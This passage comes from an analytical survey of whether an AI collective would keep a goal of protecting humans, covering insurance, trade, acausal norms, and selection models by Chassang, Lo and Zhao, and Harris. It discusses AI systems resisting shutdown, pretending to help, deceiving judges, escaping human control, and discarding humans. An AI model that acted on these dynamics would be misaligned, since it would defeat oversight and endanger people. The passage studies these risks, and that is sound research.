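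If the members can't verify one another, they may not be able to keep a universal rule either, because a later majority could narrow it. The rule's benefit to them depends on how much safer it is than the narrow one. If the universal rule has a 0.0007 chance of later failing a member in this way, it reduces the 0.001 risk by only 0.0003. Protecting humans is then worth a total of 0.4, which is less than what the members give up to do it.

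So the insurance argument works only if the collective can keep a universal rule much better than a narrower one. This is possible, because a narrow rule has to define what counts as a successor. If two members merge and half of the result later breaks away, both halves might claim protection, or neither. A rule that protects every individual avoids the question of ancestry, though it still has to define what an individual is.

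Newcomers are another problem for a closed list. An agent that arrives later and isn't on the list has no reason to respect the rights of the agents who are, and might become stronger than them. The members could remove this danger by admitting any newcomer powerful enough to threaten them, but that would still leave humans out.

The details of the rule may depend on when the members adopt it. Early on, while humans still have some power, members have a reason other than insurance to include them. Bukatin acknowledges that his 2023 argument does not cover the transition to superintelligence, which he thinks may be a particularly vulnerable period. The transition may also be humans' best opportunity to get a universal rule adopted, since the members will need their agreement less later.

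### Appeals to stronger agents elsewhere

A collective with no rivals on Earth might still be weak compared with something elsewhere. In Scott Alexander's short story "The Demiurge's Older Brother", a new superintelligence works out a pact with a hypothetical older one, under which the stronger shows restraint towards the weaker. Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever powerful beings shape the universe at the largest scale, such as advanced civilizations or the operators of a simulation. He has suggested that AI systems should respect the norms these beings might share.

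Chakrabarti (2025) presents several such arguments in an open letter to future AI systems, which he hopes will be trained on it. The letter updates a 2023 letter by Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and a fourth author. He warns that an AI system may be inside a simulation designed to test how it treats humans. He adds that aliens may have received decades of radio signals from Earth, so they would know if an AI had replaced humans.

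Sparing humans would take so few resources that even a remote chance of punishment by stronger agents could matter. If it means giving up the sunlight that reaches Earth, 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, a collective should do so to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. But stronger agents might instead prefer civilizations that don't waste sunlight on their makers. If sparing humans has a 20 in 10 billion chance of saving the collective and an 18 in 10 billion chance of dooming it, the net gain of 2 in 10 billion is smaller than the 4.5 in 10 billion given up. Nobody knows how to estimate either chance.

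The stronger agents' behaviour would also have to depend on how the collective treats humans. A collective could keep its bargains with every agent able to detect a betrayal, and betray those that can't. A stronger agent that examined the collective would find it a reliable partner for agents like itself, and might not care whether it betrays weaker ones.

Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) is more about general norms than particular bargains. Agents interact "acausally" when they have no contact but adjust their behaviour by reasoning about one another. Critch thinks civilizations reasoning this way would probably agree to respect boundaries, such as the walls of a home or the border of a country, and to cross them only with the consent of those inside. He extends this to aliens, who should get our consent before visiting Earth. Such a norm would protect humans well from a collective that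 followed it.

But Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey these norms, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety. A review of the post adds that agents with less to fear from others have less reason to be nice to them. It is also unclear whether humans would count as "others". We may not be advanced enough, or our treatment of animals may already mark us as norm-breakers with no claim to protection.

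One argument in Chakrabarti's letter, about the agents that an AI system will itself create, is better suited to a collective. Because nothing travels faster than light, a collective spread across many stars couldn't fully control its distant parts, which might develop goals of their own. By sparing its makers, the collective could help establish a norm that created agents don't eliminate their creators. Every generation of a self-improving collective expects to build more capable successors, so the danger of being eliminated by them is more likely to arise than a future accident with a 0.0001 chance of happening.

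The collective would rely on setting an example only if it couldn't build the norm directly into its successors. If it could, it might make them spare their makers and still treat humans however it liked. The example would be most useful when the collective could influence its successors but not choose their goals.

All these appeals initially produce policies rather than final goals. A collective would have no reason to continue these policies if it became confident that it wasn't in a simulation and that nobody stronger existed. Critch leaves open whether the norms he describes are final or instrumental, and notes that evolution and discussion can turn either kind into the other. A collective could therefore come to value sparing humans for its own sake, but it could also stop valuing this for its own sake and continue it only as a policy.

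### Trade and legal rights

Members might also leave humans unharmed because they benefit from dealing with humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights.

They argue that under present law humans and such systems would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. An AI system is its developer's property, and the developer will want to switch it off or reprogram it if its goals only partly match the developer's, which gives the system a reason to resist. Legal penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects the developer to shut it down.

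A right not to be shut down wouldn't solve the problem on its own either. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and it would benefit one side roughly as much as it harmed the other. Contracts are different because both sides gain. For example, humans might provide computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Courts could enforce billions of these small bargains, but not a general peace treaty, because a serious breach might leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. A side that attacked would also lose all future bargains.

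This table gives invented payoffs for a conflict without trade. The first number in each pair is the humans' payoff.

| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets 1 more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3. If lasting peace also brings trade worth 5 to each side, mutual peace is worth 8, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4. In this example, trade makes peace possible because neither side gains by attacking first, but it doesn't guarantee peace. If each side expects the other to attack, both still will, because staying peaceful would bring 0 and attacking would bring 1.

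If trade with humans is worth 5 to an AI collective and attacking them is worth 4, the collective has a self-interested reason to keep the peace. That reason may not last if the collective keeps getting stronger. Once it can seize everything humans own at little risk, attacking might be worth 50, and humans would need to offer something much more valuable than the current trade.

Salib and Goldstein think humans may have something to offer for longer than many people expect, because trade depends on comparative advantage. Say a member of a collective can check 1,000 designs or make 100 repairs in an hour, while a human can check one design or make two repairs. The member could check ten designs in the time it takes to make one repair, while the human could check only half a design in the time they take to make one. If the member checks one design for the human in exchange for each repair,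 both gain, even though the member is better at both jobs.

This shows that trading with humans can be better for the collective than ignoring them, but not that it is better than replacing them. Suppose a person's work is worth 2 units a day to the collective, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth 50 units a day if the collective's members used them. The collective then gains 48 units a day by taking them. The person couldn't earn enough to rent them at that price, so humans would depend much more on what they owned than on what they could do.

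The members might respect human property because they relied on the same legal system for their own. In a version of this argument, Chakrabarti's letter suggests that an AI system could improve its chances of keeping its own property by showing future partners that it respects the conditions humans need to live. But a legal system can protect property among the strong while denying equal protection to the weak. In 1823, the United States Supreme Court refused to recognise land titles that private buyers had acquired directly from Native Americans. Settlers with titles from the government could still rely on the courts.

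Trade also leaves out those who have nothing to sell. Infants, most wild animals and obsolete AI systems can't make contracts or repay a favour. Hume imagined creatures so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of compassion, but that justice would not apply to them and they could have no property. Adults with something to trade could protect their own children, but the animals might have no one to protect them.

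Salib and Goldstein say that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways even with these rights in place. They regard the rights as a foundation for imposing further legal duties on AI systems. The gains from trade alone support only a policy of protecting humans, which lapses when keeping them takes more resources than they provide. The law might delay this, because the collective's members could find it worthwhile to maintain a general system of rights even when they no longer gained from trading with humans. As in the insurance argument, they would then have to ask whether they could exclude humans from the system without endangering themselves.

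### Counting weaker agents as part of the collective

*Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* suggests that an AI system with the goal of preserving itself might define that self broadly enough to include humans and other living things. It would then protect them much as people protect their own bodies.

The essay gives two reasons why a self-interested system might protect weaker agents. First, diversity helps life survive disasters. When an asteroid struck the Earth, the dominant dinosaurs died out, while smaller and more varied animals survived. A system that kept many forms of life around it would have allies and backups in a crisis. Second, a system that keeps changing its hardware and code may conclude that its striving to survive is the only constant part of it. It would find the same striving in every other organism and might come to regard them all as part of itself.

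The essay calls these intuition pumps, not proofs, and concedes that a narrower idea of the self would probably win in the short term. A commenter objects that selection among individual AI systems works faster than selection among groups, so humans might be gone before a broader idea of the self became an advantage. The author replies that a superintelligence could foresee the advantage before selection favored it.

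Even with perfect foresight, a collective that valued diversity for its own safety wouldn't need eight billion humans. It could keep a few thousand, or store human genomes and revive the species if necessary. Another commenter objects to the appeal to striving because recognising a feature of yourself in others doesn't make them part of you. Someone can see that a mosquito is striving to survive and still swat it.

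Being part of the collective wouldn't guarantee a human's safety. People identify with their bodies but will still have a diseased appendix removed. A collective that identified with life as a whole might sacrifice some living things for the good of the rest, and would see this as looking after itself.

Still, defining itself to include humans could lead a collective directly to a final goal of protecting them. If it wants to preserve itself for its own sake, and humans are part of what it means by "itself", it has a reason to preserve them whether or not they are useful. This reason would last only if the broad definition was part of the goal from the start. If the collective had adopted the definition because diversity was useful, it could narrow the definition once diversity no longer seemed necessary.

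A collective needs a definition of membership anyway, because its members join, merge and split. Its founders could name humans as members in its rules, and checking those rules would be easier than checking whether an AI system feels at one with all life. Humans would then have whatever protection membership gave them, but the other members might still be able to expel them. In the model of seven members, expelling powerless humans would not make any of the seven less safe.

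## Whether competition removes a costly goal

A collective could lose a protective goal even if none of its members ever gave it up. Suppose some members spend part of their resources on humans, while others spend everything on copying themselves. The second group multiplies faster, and in time hardly any members with the goal are left.

### The selection argument

Competition could remove a goal of protecting weaker agents through natural selection. This requires a population whose members differ, successors that inherit the differences, and differences that affect how many successors each member has. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue that AI systems increasingly meet these conditions, because families of models multiply as people deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing power, money and attention. Dan Hendrycks raised the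 concern earlier in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which, according to Lo and Zhao, examines how competition among AI developers can favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources.

Selection removes the goal of protecting humans faster when members give up more resources for it. Suppose 99.9 per cent of a collective's members use 1 per cent of their resources to protect humans, the rest use none, and each member's number of successors is proportional to the resources it has left. The ratio of members with the goal to members without it then falls by 1 per cent in each generation. After 1,000 generations, about 4 per cent of members have the goal. If protecting humans took a tenth of their resources instead, the ratio would halve in less than seven generations.

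If sparing humans means giving up only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, the ratio of agents with this goal to agents without it takes about 1.5 billion generations to halve. This supports Christiano's view that there is almost no selection against very slight kindness. The argument that competition removes the goal is much stronger for a collective that has not yet left the Earth, because it would have to give up a far larger share of its resources.

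Heylighen doubts that language models compete in this way. They produce outputs for others and take their goals from prompts, so in his view they have no drive to dominate or compete for resources. If so, the models that spread are presumably the ones people find useful, and a model that cared about humans might spread faster than one that didn't.

But selection can favour a model that has no drive to spread, because the model's behaviour could lead people or other AI systems to run more copies of it. A system can also be useful to customers without protecting the weak, since infants and wild animals aren't customers. And if AI systems come to decide which systems to run, usefulness to people will no longer determine which ones spread.

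### The farming game

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses a game about farms to study whether the members of a population could keep one another aligned after humans had lost all control over them. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. In each round, every barley farm meets a randomly chosen hops farm, and the two make beer only if both agree to trade. Each farm then sends a share s of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms close, and new ones replace them. The more a farm has invested, the more likely a new farm is to inherit its rules.

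Each farm has a short constitution of rules, which its partner can read before deciding whether to trade. Farms can therefore punish one another by refusing to trade, because a farm makes no beer without a partner.

The humans in this game give the farms nothing in return, so protecting them is harder to maintain than cooperation within a human society. Punishing cheats can make a whole society more successful, but farms that force one another to supply the humans don't grow any faster as a group.

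### Why chains of enforcement unravel

A trait is evolutionarily stable if it drives out rare alternatives once it is common in a population. Suppose every farm sends half its beer to humans and trades with anyone. If one farm's rules change so that it sends nothing, it can invest twice as much as its neighbours, and its descendants take over. Plain altruism is therefore not evolutionarily stable.

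The farms could refuse to trade with any farm that doesn't share, which would leave a selfish farm without partners. But a farm might keep sharing and stop checking whether its partners share. The others still trade with it, so it grows as fast as they do, and nothing prevents such careless farms from becoming more common by chance. Once more than half the farms are careless, a selfish farm can trade with enough of them to grow faster than the farms that send away half their beer.

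Adding a rule against trading with careless farms doesn't solve the problem, because a farm can drop that rule without losing any partners unless another rule enforces it. Chassang proves that every finite chain of such rules can unravel this way, starting with the last one.

His remedy is a rule that a farm must share with humans and trade only with farms that have the same set of rules, including this one. He calls a farm that follows it an altruistic norm enforcer. If a farm drops any of the rules, all the norm enforcers stop trading with it.

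Suppose a small share ε of the farms has turned selfish. A selfish farm can trade only with another selfish farm, so it finds a partner with probability ε and invests all its beer. A norm enforcer finds a partner with probability 1 − ε and invests what remains after sharing. The norm enforcers grow faster if

(1 − s)(1 − ε) > ε, or equivalently ε < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

If they send half their beer to humans, the norm enforcers will drive out the selfish farms as long as fewer than a third of the farms are selfish.

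Norm enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that share generously but don't punish others, so they lose good partners. A population in which every farm is selfish is also evolutionarily stable, because a lone norm enforcer there would refuse every partner and make no beer.

### Repeated mutation

A rule that resists rare changes can still fail if changes keep happening. Several farms may turn selfish in quick succession and push the selfish share above a third. A population of selfish farms could also shift to enforcing the norm, but this is less likely because enforcers don't grow faster than selfish farms until they make up more than two-thirds of the population.

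Chassang calculates the long-run result for N farms that are all either norm enforcers or selfish. One farm closes at a time, and rare mutations turn norm enforcers selfish as often as they do the reverse. If one farm in a population of norm enforcers turns selfish, the probability that its descendants take over is

1/(2 − s)^(N − 1)

If one farm in a selfish population becomes a norm enforcer, the probability that its descendants take over is

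((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N − 1)

The probability that norm enforcement takes over, divided by the probability that selfishness does, is (1 − s)^(N − 1). The norm enforcers' average long-run share of the population can't be larger than this ratio. With ten farms (N = 10) that send half their beer to humans (s = 0.5), selfishness takes over about once in 38 attempts and norm enforcement once in 19,683, so the norm enforcers' long-run share is at most 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.

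This bound may be uninformative about any period that matters to humans. With 100 farms, the probability that a single selfish farm takes over is only about 4 in 10¹⁸, so norm enforcement could last an extremely long time if mutations were rare. But it is optimistic to assume that mutations are equally likely in both directions because, as Chassang points out, there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

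A smaller sacrifice makes the odds more even. If ten farms sent 1 per cent of their beer to humans instead of half, the norm enforcers' long-run share would be about 48 per cent. Humans would still be in danger, because nobody would supply them about half the time, and they might not survive the first such period.

### A rule that relaxes

Norm enforcers do badly when they are a minority because they keep giving beer away and refusing partners when few others do the same. Chassang therefore proposes a pragmatic norm enforcer, which adjusts its behaviour to how common its own type is. When its type is a minority, it trades with everyone and sends nothing to humans. Once its type is common enough, it trades only with its own type, and when its type is more common still, it begins to share.

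In one of his calculations, once pragmatic farms make up half the population, they begin to refuse other types. They send no beer to humans until they make up 85 per cent. Each then sends more as their proportion grows, reaching a quarter of its beer at 90 per cent and the full share, half its beer, at 95 per cent.

Pragmatic farms are never at a disadvantage against selfish ones if they start sharing late enough. If the full share is one-half, they must wait until they make up at least two-thirds of the farms. In the model with only pragmatic and selfish farms, Chassang proves that the population then spends at least half its time entirely pragmatic, if mutations are rare enough. For ten farms, this is up from 0.2 per cent.

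The pragmatic rule protects the goal better than it protects humans. If a collective stopped feeding people whenever the goal's supporters were too few, it might start again only after the people had all died. To avoid this, it could always provide a guaranteed minimum and cut only the help beyond that. The supporters would still be at a disadvantage while they were in the minority, but a small one if the minimum were small.

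### The simulation

Chassang also had AI agents play the game, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making all the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. The farms also had to learn which seeds grew well, and their constitutions were their only memory. Forty farms closed each round. For each farm, there was a 25 per cent chance that the model would rewrite one principle from scratch, based only on the latest round. Every farm then revised its whole constitution to reflect what it had learned.

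Chassang tested four constitutions, with ten runs of each. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution, which in most cases told them to send at least half their beer to humans. The pragmatic constitution allowed 30 per cent if the trading partner had no commitment to share.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
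|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Altruistic norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The self-covering rule raised the share of beer that humans received, but hardly changed the amount. Farms that refused more partners made less beer. The pragmatic constitution did better on both measures, although its advantage in amount was only borderline statistically significant. Chassang found the same broad pattern with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

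Alignment declined under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, humans received about 6 per cent of the beer under each of the first three. Most farms' commitments to humans gradually weakened, became conditional, or were replaced by advice about growth and seeds. A collective could lose its goal in the same way if it had to store its values and working knowledge in one limited space.

The decline reflects frequent rewriting as well as any effect of competition. Chassang chose high rates of rewriting and closure to make the simulations cheaper. A constitution had room for ten principles, and each principle had about a 2.5 per cent chance of being replaced per round. At that rate, only about 8 per cent of the original principles would survive 100 rounds even if selection had no effect. The differences between the constitutions are therefore more informative than the fact that all of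 them failed.

The simulated pragmatic rule also differed from the mathematical one in that its farms never planned to stop sharing completely. When the average share sent to humans in the previous round fell below 40 per cent, the farms relaxed their trading rules but still required a partner to send something. This suggests that a pragmatic rule can help without letting humans' supply fall to zero, though ten runs of one version are not much evidence.

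### Visible rules and shared production

All these results depend on farms being able to see one another's constitutions. If a selfish farm could pass for a norm enforcer, every norm enforcer would trade with it even though it kept all its beer. It would do better than real norm enforcers whenever pretending took fewer resources than they gave to humans.

A member could publish an excellent constitution and ignore it, so seeing the constitution may not be enough. Chassang suggests that members might instead judge one another by their observable behaviour. He would also train agents to recognise misbehaviour in others, keep evidence of it and report it clearly. In a large collective, this could catch more misbehaviour than a central monitor, but members would need a way to tell honest reports from false accusations against rivals.

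The farms also depend on one another to make beer. If an excluded farm could make more than half as much beer alone as it made with the others, it would grow faster than norm enforcers that gave half their beer to humans. Chassang acknowledges that members can't discipline one another if production becomes heavily concentrated. A superintelligent member that could run its own mines, factories and power stations would have little reason to fear a boycott.

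The farms pass on complete constitutions, but real agents may spread ideas without copying themselves. Chassang thinks this better describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents used a message board to share goals and methods. A selfish idea could then spread through a collective even if the member that started it had no successors.

### Helping humans as a hedge

The AI systems in Lo and Zhao's model have a reason to help humans that Chassang's farms lack, which is that humans can repair the AI systems. Copies of an AI model share software, data and hardware, so one failure can stop all of them. If humans then restore the copies that have been helpful, a family of models that helps humans is more likely to survive.

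The model divides AI systems into families, each with a heritable probability that any one of its copies helps humans. A copy that helps gives up a fraction c of its normal growth. In each AI generation, there is a probability p of a failure that affects the whole family. After a failure, humans restore a helpful copy with probability q and an unhelpful copy with probability 1 − q, so q measures how accurately they direct their help. Let k be the systems' ability to repair themselves, as a fraction of what humans can do for each copy. If humans provide only repairs, the proportion of helpful copies that selection favours is

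f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q)/(2q − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2q − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is more than one.

This works like insurance because a family's growth multiplies across generations. A family that grows by half in each of 49 generations and loses everything in the fiftieth ends with nothing. Giving up some growth in ordinary times can therefore leave a family larger in the long run. In Bukatin's insurance argument, the members foresee that they might need protection. Here, families that happen to help are more likely to survive even if nobody foresees that need.

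Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping humans takes 10 per cent of a copy's growth. If humans direct their repairs perfectly and the systems can't repair themselves, selection favours helping in 20 per cent of copies. If humans are only 95 per cent accurate, that share falls to about 15 per cent. If the systems can also do a tenth as much repair work as humans, the share falls to about 4 per cent.

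With these figures, the formula implies that helping disappears if humans are less than about 86 per cent accurate, even when the systems depend on them completely. It also disappears once the systems' ability to repair themselves reaches about a fifth of what humans provide, however accurate humans are.

Humans could do better by also rewarding helpful copies in ordinary times. If they were 95 per cent accurate and each reward was worth at least 11 per cent of a copy's normal growth, the expected reward would cover what the copy gave up by helping. Lo and Zhao show that selection would then favour families in which every copy helped.

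### How the hedge can fail

AI systems could stop depending on humans without anyone intending it. If self-repair becomes a more productive use of resources than earning repairs from humans, selection switches from favoring help for humans to favoring self-repair. The switch is abrupt in the model because families that do both grow more slowly than families that do only the more productive one.

Growth can have the same effect without new technology. Suppose humans have a fixed capacity for repairs and the systems' own repair ability starts at 3 per cent of what humans can offer each copy. If the number of copies grows tenfold, humans can offer each one only a tenth as much. The systems' own ability is then 30 per cent of what humans can offer, well past the threshold in the example above.

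Humans may also stop directing their help accurately, because finding out which systems are helpful takes effort and people who make no effort may benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao treat this too as a matter of selection, in which people who avoid the effort leave more descendants. Human institutions could change much faster than that, in either direction, but they would also be tempted to leave the checking to others.

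Even if some helping survives, it may not be enough. Suppose a helpful copy does as much good for human population growth as an unhelpful one does harm, and AI systems come to affect that growth far more than anything else does. Humans then need more than half the copies to be helpful. In the example above, selection favours at most 20 per cent of copies being helpful.

The same starting conditions can also lead to opposite results by chance. If more humans can provide more repairs, a growing human population makes helping more worthwhile, and more helping lets the population grow further. A decline reinforces itself in the same way. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened, helping reached the level humans needed within ten human generations in 52 per cent of runs. That figure depends on invented parameters.

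In this model, AI systems that can't repair themselves at all never drive human numbers to zero, because they decline too as they lose the humans who repair them. A superintelligent collective would probably be very good at repairing itself, so the need for human repairers would offer little protection. This hedge seems more useful during the transition to superintelligence than after it.

### When human control ends

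As long as humans control which systems run, they can punish unhelpful ones directly. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that reduces the growth of any system that humans judge unhelpful. Unhelpful systems still outgrow helpful ones if the penalty is too weak, but too strong a penalty can favour systems that only appear helpful, because humans sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake.

Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Humans penalise systems they judge unhelpful by cutting their growth, but 10 per cent of these judgments are wrong. Genuine helpers then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. With a 30 per cent penalty, they keep about 87 per cent of the maximum growth, while pretenders keep 85 per cent. With a 90 per cent penalty, helpers keep only about 82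 per cent, and pretenders grow fastest.

Even if control produces genuinely helpful systems, it changes only which systems are common when control ends. After that, selection depends on how humans treat the systems. Suppose humans repair all systems equally, helping takes 5 per cent of growth, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of fully helpful systems to unhelpful ones then falls to about 8 per cent of its original value in that time.

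The decline can also be slow. In three other simulated cases, at least 87 per cent of behaviour was still helpful on average during the first human generation after control ended, but selection favoured proportions between 20 and 48 per cent. Behaviour typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to those levels, depending on the case. A test soon after humans gave up control would therefore provide little evidence about whether the helpful behaviour would last.

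### Systems that design their successors

Biological mutations are mostly small and random, but a superintelligent collective would design its successors, which might have little in common with their predecessors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models evolution as a branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design. Each program produces successors, and humans decide how much computing power those successors get. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness.

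A program's immediate fitness doesn't determine its long-run success. Suppose program A's line of descent triples in the first generation but grows by 10 per cent in each later one, while program B's grows by 50 per cent in every generation. After ten generations, A's line is about seven times its original size and B's is about 58 times. Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which a line of descent multiplies per generation over the long run. The exponent is 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B.

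A protective goal that at first slows down the members of a collective who hold it could still spread if those members designed better successors. For example, they might check their designs carefully to preserve concern for humans, and the same checks might also catch ruinous faults. But members that cared only about their own projects would also have a reason to check for such faults, so the protective goal might give no lasting advantage.

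Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a program may design worse successors. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has a fixed minimum chance of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself, so a good design survives even if most attempts to improve on it fail.

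Even if locking stops every copy of a program from losing its goal of protecting humans, programs with that goal can still become rarer. If a locked program that protects humans has a fitness of 1.98 and one that doesn't has a fitness of 2, the ratio of protective programs to the others falls by 1 per cent in each generation, as in the first example. Locking helps humans only if humans give the most computing power to the systems that protect them.

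Human judges who try to reward useful systems might also reward deception. Suppose a system can earn up to 10 units of computing power by being genuinely useful and up to 4 by deceiving the judges. Only a system that does as well as possible at both can reach 14, so a population that approaches the highest fitness must approach the maximum reward for deception as well as for usefulness. The proof assumes that the two rewards add together and that successors inherit each ability independently. If deception made systems less useful, selection might limit it.

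Harris suggests basing rewards on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. Systems might still exploit the tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people. This would be hard to do for a protective goal, because nobody has an objective test of whether a system truly cares about the weak. An automatic measure of human welfare would have the same weakness as the gate that counted how many towns got help within an hour.

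Selecting for high average fitness may also not be enough to keep humans safe. Harris notes that if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the danger remains even when almost every program is close to the best. A collective of 10,000 members might need to care more about its worst member than about its average one.

### Where the models disagree

| | Chassang | Lo and Zhao | Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
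| Who affects which systems multiply | Other AI systems, by agreeing or refusing to trade | Humans, by repairing or rewarding systems, until the systems can manage alone | Humans, by allocating computing power |
| What can keep protection going | A boycott of members that don't protect humans | Human help that is accurate and hard to replace | Rewards that go to systems that really protect humans |
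| What can end it | Hidden rules, self-sufficient members or repeated mutation | Self-repair, growth or careless humans | Systems that can deceive the people who judge them |

The models differ most when a collective no longer needs humans. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection then removes all costly help. In Chassang's model, the help can continue for as long as the members need one another. This is because Lo and Zhao assume that AI families never refuse to deal with one another, while Chassang assumes that farms never need human repairs.

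The two mechanisms could work together. After a failure, members of a collective could repair only the members that had protected humans, which would replace human repairers with far more capable ones. Like human repairers, each member could save effort by leaving the checking to others. Chassang's self-covering rule addresses this problem because members would also refuse to repair anyone who didn't check.

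But Harris's result about deception weakens that arrangement. If members received repairs for appearing to protect humans, selection would favour members that only appeared to protect them as well as members that did. Chassang avoids the problem by assuming that constitutions are visible. Lo and Zhao partly avoid it by assuming that systems able to fool human controllers can't fool the humans who later decide which members to repair.

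The models also lead to different advice about punishment. Chassang warns that agents learn to get round weak safeguards, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics when the dose is too low. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties that are too strong favour evasion. Both could be right, since a safeguard can be hard to get round without heavily penalising systems that it wrongly judges unhelpful. It may be safer for a collective to improve its judgments than to increase its penalties.

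None of the models covers a collective that plans its own evolution. Harris leaves out communication and coalitions, Chassang's farms follow inherited rules, and Lo and Zhao's systems don't reason about their survival. Members of such a collective that understood the selection argument could change the conditions it depends on.

The simplest change would be for every member of the collective to share the burden of protecting humans. Lo and Zhao point out that a benefit every AI family receives gives no advantage to the family that provides it. By the same reasoning, a burden every member shares puts none at a disadvantage. If the collective took 1 per cent of all resources for humans before dividing the rest, members that cared about humans would grow just as fast as members that didn't.

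This would keep the number of members willing to defend the levy from steadily declining, but members could still hide resources or vote to abolish it. The collective would also still face outside competition. If a rival collective devoted no resources to humans and both could keep expanding, the protective collective's size relative to its rival would fall by 1 per cent in each generation.

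## Evidence from groups of present AI systems

No existing group of AI agents is a superintelligence, so nobody has seen one keep or lose a protective goal. Researchers have instead studied whether ordinary language models keep other traits, such as assigned values or a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Most of these studies change only the agent's context, which is the text in front of it, or its memory, which is the notes it carries from one task to the next. An operator can reverse such a change by deleting the notes. These studies don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which hold whatever lasting goals the model has. A collective that redesigned itself could change much more, and its changes would be harder to undo.

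### Values that were missing from the start

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether agents keep the values they are assigned. They built 1,238 characters from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each character had a biography, a speaking style and a position on two scales. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones, and the other runs from concern with survival and security to concern with self-expression.

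Language models played these characters, who talked in pairs about topics such as water limits for farmers. Each character had about six conversations, and a summary of each was added to the character's memory afterward. A separate model then judged which values each character had expressed.

| Model | Characters that showed their assigned values at the start | Characters that later drifted | Traditional and survival-minded at the end (10.3% assigned) | Balanced on both scales at the end (19.8% assigned) |
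|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% | 6.6% |

The first two columns of figures use the stricter of two scoring rules. Few characters drifted, yet the population ended up far from the one the researchers had specified. This is possible because drift is measured from the values a character expressed in its first two conversations, while the last two columns compare the final values with the assigned ones.

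Suppose a designer gives 60 of a collective's 100 members a protective goal, but 20 of those 60 never act on it. Even if no member changes after that, so that drift is zero, only 40 members protect humans, and they lose every majority vote. Something similar seems to have happened in the study. With GPT-4o, the traditional and survival-minded group grew by about 8 percentage points, and drift in 1.9 per cent of characters can explain only a small part of that growth.

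The low drift figures may also understate drift. They compare a character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so a late change counts for less. Each character also had only six conversations. If 1.9 per cent of the remaining characters drifted in each further set of six, about 15 per cent would be left after a hundred sets. At Gemma's rate of 6.4 per cent, almost none would be left. Nobody has tested whether the rate stays constant.

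Characters with a persuasive style had three to five times the odds of failing to show their assigned values. Atif and colleagues suspect that an instruction to persuade brings out general habits of argument that compete with the assigned values. Biographies also seem to have interfered. In a smaller test of 82 characters without them, GPT-4o showed the assigned values 71 per cent of the time. A member of a collective might therefore fail to adopt a protective goal because its other instructions compete with that goal.

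This is evidence about installing a goal more than about keeping one, and playing a character is not the same as having a final goal. The judge is also unreliable, since its agreement with two human readers was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent failures may therefore be misreadings. A superintelligent member would probably be much better at expressing the values it was given, but that wouldn't show that it held them.

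### Groups that learn only from themselves

A group that starts with the right values could still forget them as it retrains. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, be completely isolated from humans, and stay safe. Let π* describe how often an ideally safe system would produce each possible text, and let Θₜ be the state of the agents after t rounds of training. If the agents train only on their own output, then

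I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I measures how much the agents' state reveals about π*. In other words, isolated agents can't learn anything new about human standards of safety. But the inequality doesn't prove that they forget what they already know, since the two sides can be equal. Agents that copied themselves perfectly would lose nothing.

In the rest of the argument, the agents train on a finite number of their own outputs, N, and a behaviour with probability p is missing from that sample with probability (1 − p)^N. Suppose a rule about protecting humans in a rare kind of disaster affects one output in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 outputs will contain no examples of it about 90 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues assume that a behaviour tends to fade whenever the sample contains nothing like it. If so, the collective will gradually forget how to protect humans in situations that seldom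 arise.

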